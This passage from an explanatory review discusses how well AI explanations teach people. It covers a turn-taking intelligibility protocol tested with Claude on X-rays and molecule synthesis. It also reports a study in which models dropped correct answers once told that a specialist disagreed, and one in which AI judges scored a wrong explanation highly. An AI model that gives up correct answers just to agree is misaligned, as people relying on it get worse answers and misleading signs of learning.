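| Generated explanation | Gates that get power only from C | None | Gates 1, 2 and 3 |

The generated explanation has the direction of the current backwards. Gate 3 needs power from gate 2 as well as from C, so the first group is empty and the test appears to reveal nothing. The mistake matters less in a circuit with a single chain of gates, because both versions separate the gates before C from those after it. But the generated explanation adds that the gates before C may be faulty "regardless of C's test outcome", although the exercise had told people that a dark bulb rules out faults in those gates.

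Ai and colleagues chose this explanation because they thought it correctly described the learned strategy. So the generated explanations may have failed partly because one was wrong, not only because they were long. Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet add-in avoided this risk by using fixed rules, not a model, to paraphrase its code.

The AI judges offered little protection against such errors. They gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to a candidate explanation that Ai and colleagues describe as fundamentally wrong about how circuits divide. They also rated the new system's explanations above the hand-made templates from earlier experiments, which had successfully taught people. Ai and colleagues conclude that ratings by models don't predict what people learn. That seems likely, but the judges used the trial's expert-written explanations as reference answers and didn't rate them, so ratings and learning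 can't be compared directly for the two sets of explanations that people saw.

### A label on every message

Michie's standard covers only what a machine teaches a person. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, extend the idea to what a person teaches a machine as well. They propose that an explanation is intelligible to its receiver if the receiver confirms it, refutes it or performs better because of it.

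In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) turned this model into a working system for a person and a language model. The two take turns, and every message contains a prediction, an explanation and a label. The first message is labelled INIT. Each later label depends on how the other side's last message compares with the sender's position, and on whether the sender changes that position in response.

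| Other side's prediction and explanation | Sender's position | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sender agrees with both | – | RATIFY |
| Sender agrees with only one | Changes | REVISE |
| Sender agrees with only one | Stays the same | REFUTE |
| Sender agrees with neither | – | REJECT |

Neither side can use REJECT until they have exchanged a minimum number of messages. Before then, a sender who agrees with neither part uses REVISE or REFUTE, again depending on whether its position changes. A session ends when both sides ratify, when either rejects, or after ten messages.

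Mestha and colleagues define intelligibility entirely by these labels:

- A session is one-way intelligible for a participant who sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT.
- It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both participants.
- It is strongly intelligible for a participant who, after any INIT, sends only RATIFY or REVISE.
- It is ultra-strongly intelligible if that participant also sends at least one REVISE.

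This definition of "ultra-strong" is much weaker than Michie's. It requires only that the learner change its position, while Michie required the learner to perform better.

Baskar and colleagues describe an X-ray case that shows how the labels work. An older system, which was not a language model, classified a chest X-ray as not showing Covid-19, partly because it gave a low probability of air-space opacification, a cloudy area where the lung should contain air. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out such an area in the right upper lobe, which was consistent with Covid. The table assumes that the radiologist diagnosed Covid and that it was too early to reject. The last three messages are invented.

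| Message | Sender | Prediction and explanation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Not Covid, opacification unlikely | INIT |
| 2 | Radiologist | Covid, opacification in right upper lobe | REFUTE |
| 3 | System | Covid, opacification in right upper lobe | REVISE |
| 4 | Radiologist | Unchanged | RATIFY |
| 5 | System | Unchanged | RATIFY |

This session is two-way intelligible. It is ultra-strongly intelligible for the system, which revised and then ratified, but not even strongly intelligible for the radiologist, who sent a REFUTE. Yet the radiologist's objection is the best evidence in the exchange of understanding on either side, because it identifies exactly what the explanation missed. Baskar and colleagues' original criteria count a refutation as a sign of understanding, but under the label definitions, the session would not have been intelligible for the radiologist at all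 if it had stopped after the second message.

### Twenty X-rays and twenty molecules

Mestha and colleagues tested the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the radiology experiment, Claude diagnosed 20 X-rays and wrote a report on each. In place of a radiologist, the researchers used a database of expert diagnoses and reports, and a language model judged whether Claude's report was consistent with the stored one. They ran the experiment five times and reported the median.

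In the drug experiment, Claude proposed ways to synthesize 20 small molecules. Two chemists, one with graduate and one with doctoral training, each worked through 20 sessions. A separate run is harder to classify because Mestha and colleagues list it among the experiments with a database, but also describe a chemist, one of the paper's authors, supplying the labels.

| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays, database | Molecules, database or author | Molecules, first chemist | Molecules, second chemist |
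|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for Claude | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

In the X-ray results, "intelligible for the human" means that Claude's diagnosis and report came to match those in the database, with a model judging the match between reports. The results therefore don't show whether people understood Claude. The number of ultra-strong sessions also had to be zero, because a database can't revise its position.

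The chemists could have revised theirs, so their zero counts are more informative. In every strongly intelligible session, the human side immediately ratified Claude's first proposal, which Mestha and colleagues call a degenerate case. The labels would have been the same whether a chemist already knew the answer, learned it from Claude or approved it without much thought. The count would also miss a chemist who refuted one message and later revised. Nobody tested whether the chemists could plan a synthesis better afterwards, and Mestha and colleagues note that a baseline would be hard to set for specialists with different expertise.

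The first chemist, who had less training in chemistry but more experience with computing, had slightly more intelligible sessions. The researchers attributed this to chance, because Claude could propose very different plans for the same molecule.

### Revising an answer or giving way

Claude revised its position in many sessions, but the REVISE label doesn't show why. The expert's message contains a prediction and an explanation, so a model can get this label either by working out what it got wrong or by copying the expert.

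Mestha and colleagues don't fully resolve this, but they look at whether performance improved. In the experiments with a database, Claude could revise only if the change raised its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and its accuracy on test data rose as the sessions got longer. The experiments with chemists had no such check, and revisions did not reliably improve performance. The researchers call it "paradoxical" that a machine could find a person's response intelligible without improving. This is not surprising if a machine can revise merely to agree, without understanding.

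Models sometimes change right answers just because someone disagrees. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes/no questions in medicine, science and law, along with the evidence needed to answer them. After each answer, they told the model that another assistant, sometimes described as a specialist, disagreed, but gave no reasons. GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its right answers when the other assistant was described as a specialist and 10.0% when it was anonymous.

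For yes/no questions, the condition for revision to raise accuracy is simple:

share of wrong answers changed ÷ share of right answers changed > a ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right before it revises, so its initial accuracy, a, is 0.9. It then changes 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If it corrects two wrong answers and gets nine right ones wrong, its accuracy falls to 83%, even though it was twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. To break even, it would have to be nine times as likely.

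All five models lost between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points of accuracy after a specialist disagreed. In a smaller test of four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough about changing its answers to avoid a loss. The protocol would usually count a changed answer as a REVISE, whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one.

The radiology experiment treated the database as always right, so a model that always deferred to it would have appeared to learn very well. A better experiment would include an expert who is sometimes wrong, then test the model on new X-rays without the expert's answers. People learning from a model could also be tested on new cases without the model's answers. These tests matter because corrections don't always carry over. In the puzzle study with GPT-4.1, instructors kept clearing up misunderstandings, but the pairs got no more accurate from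 one puzzle to the next.
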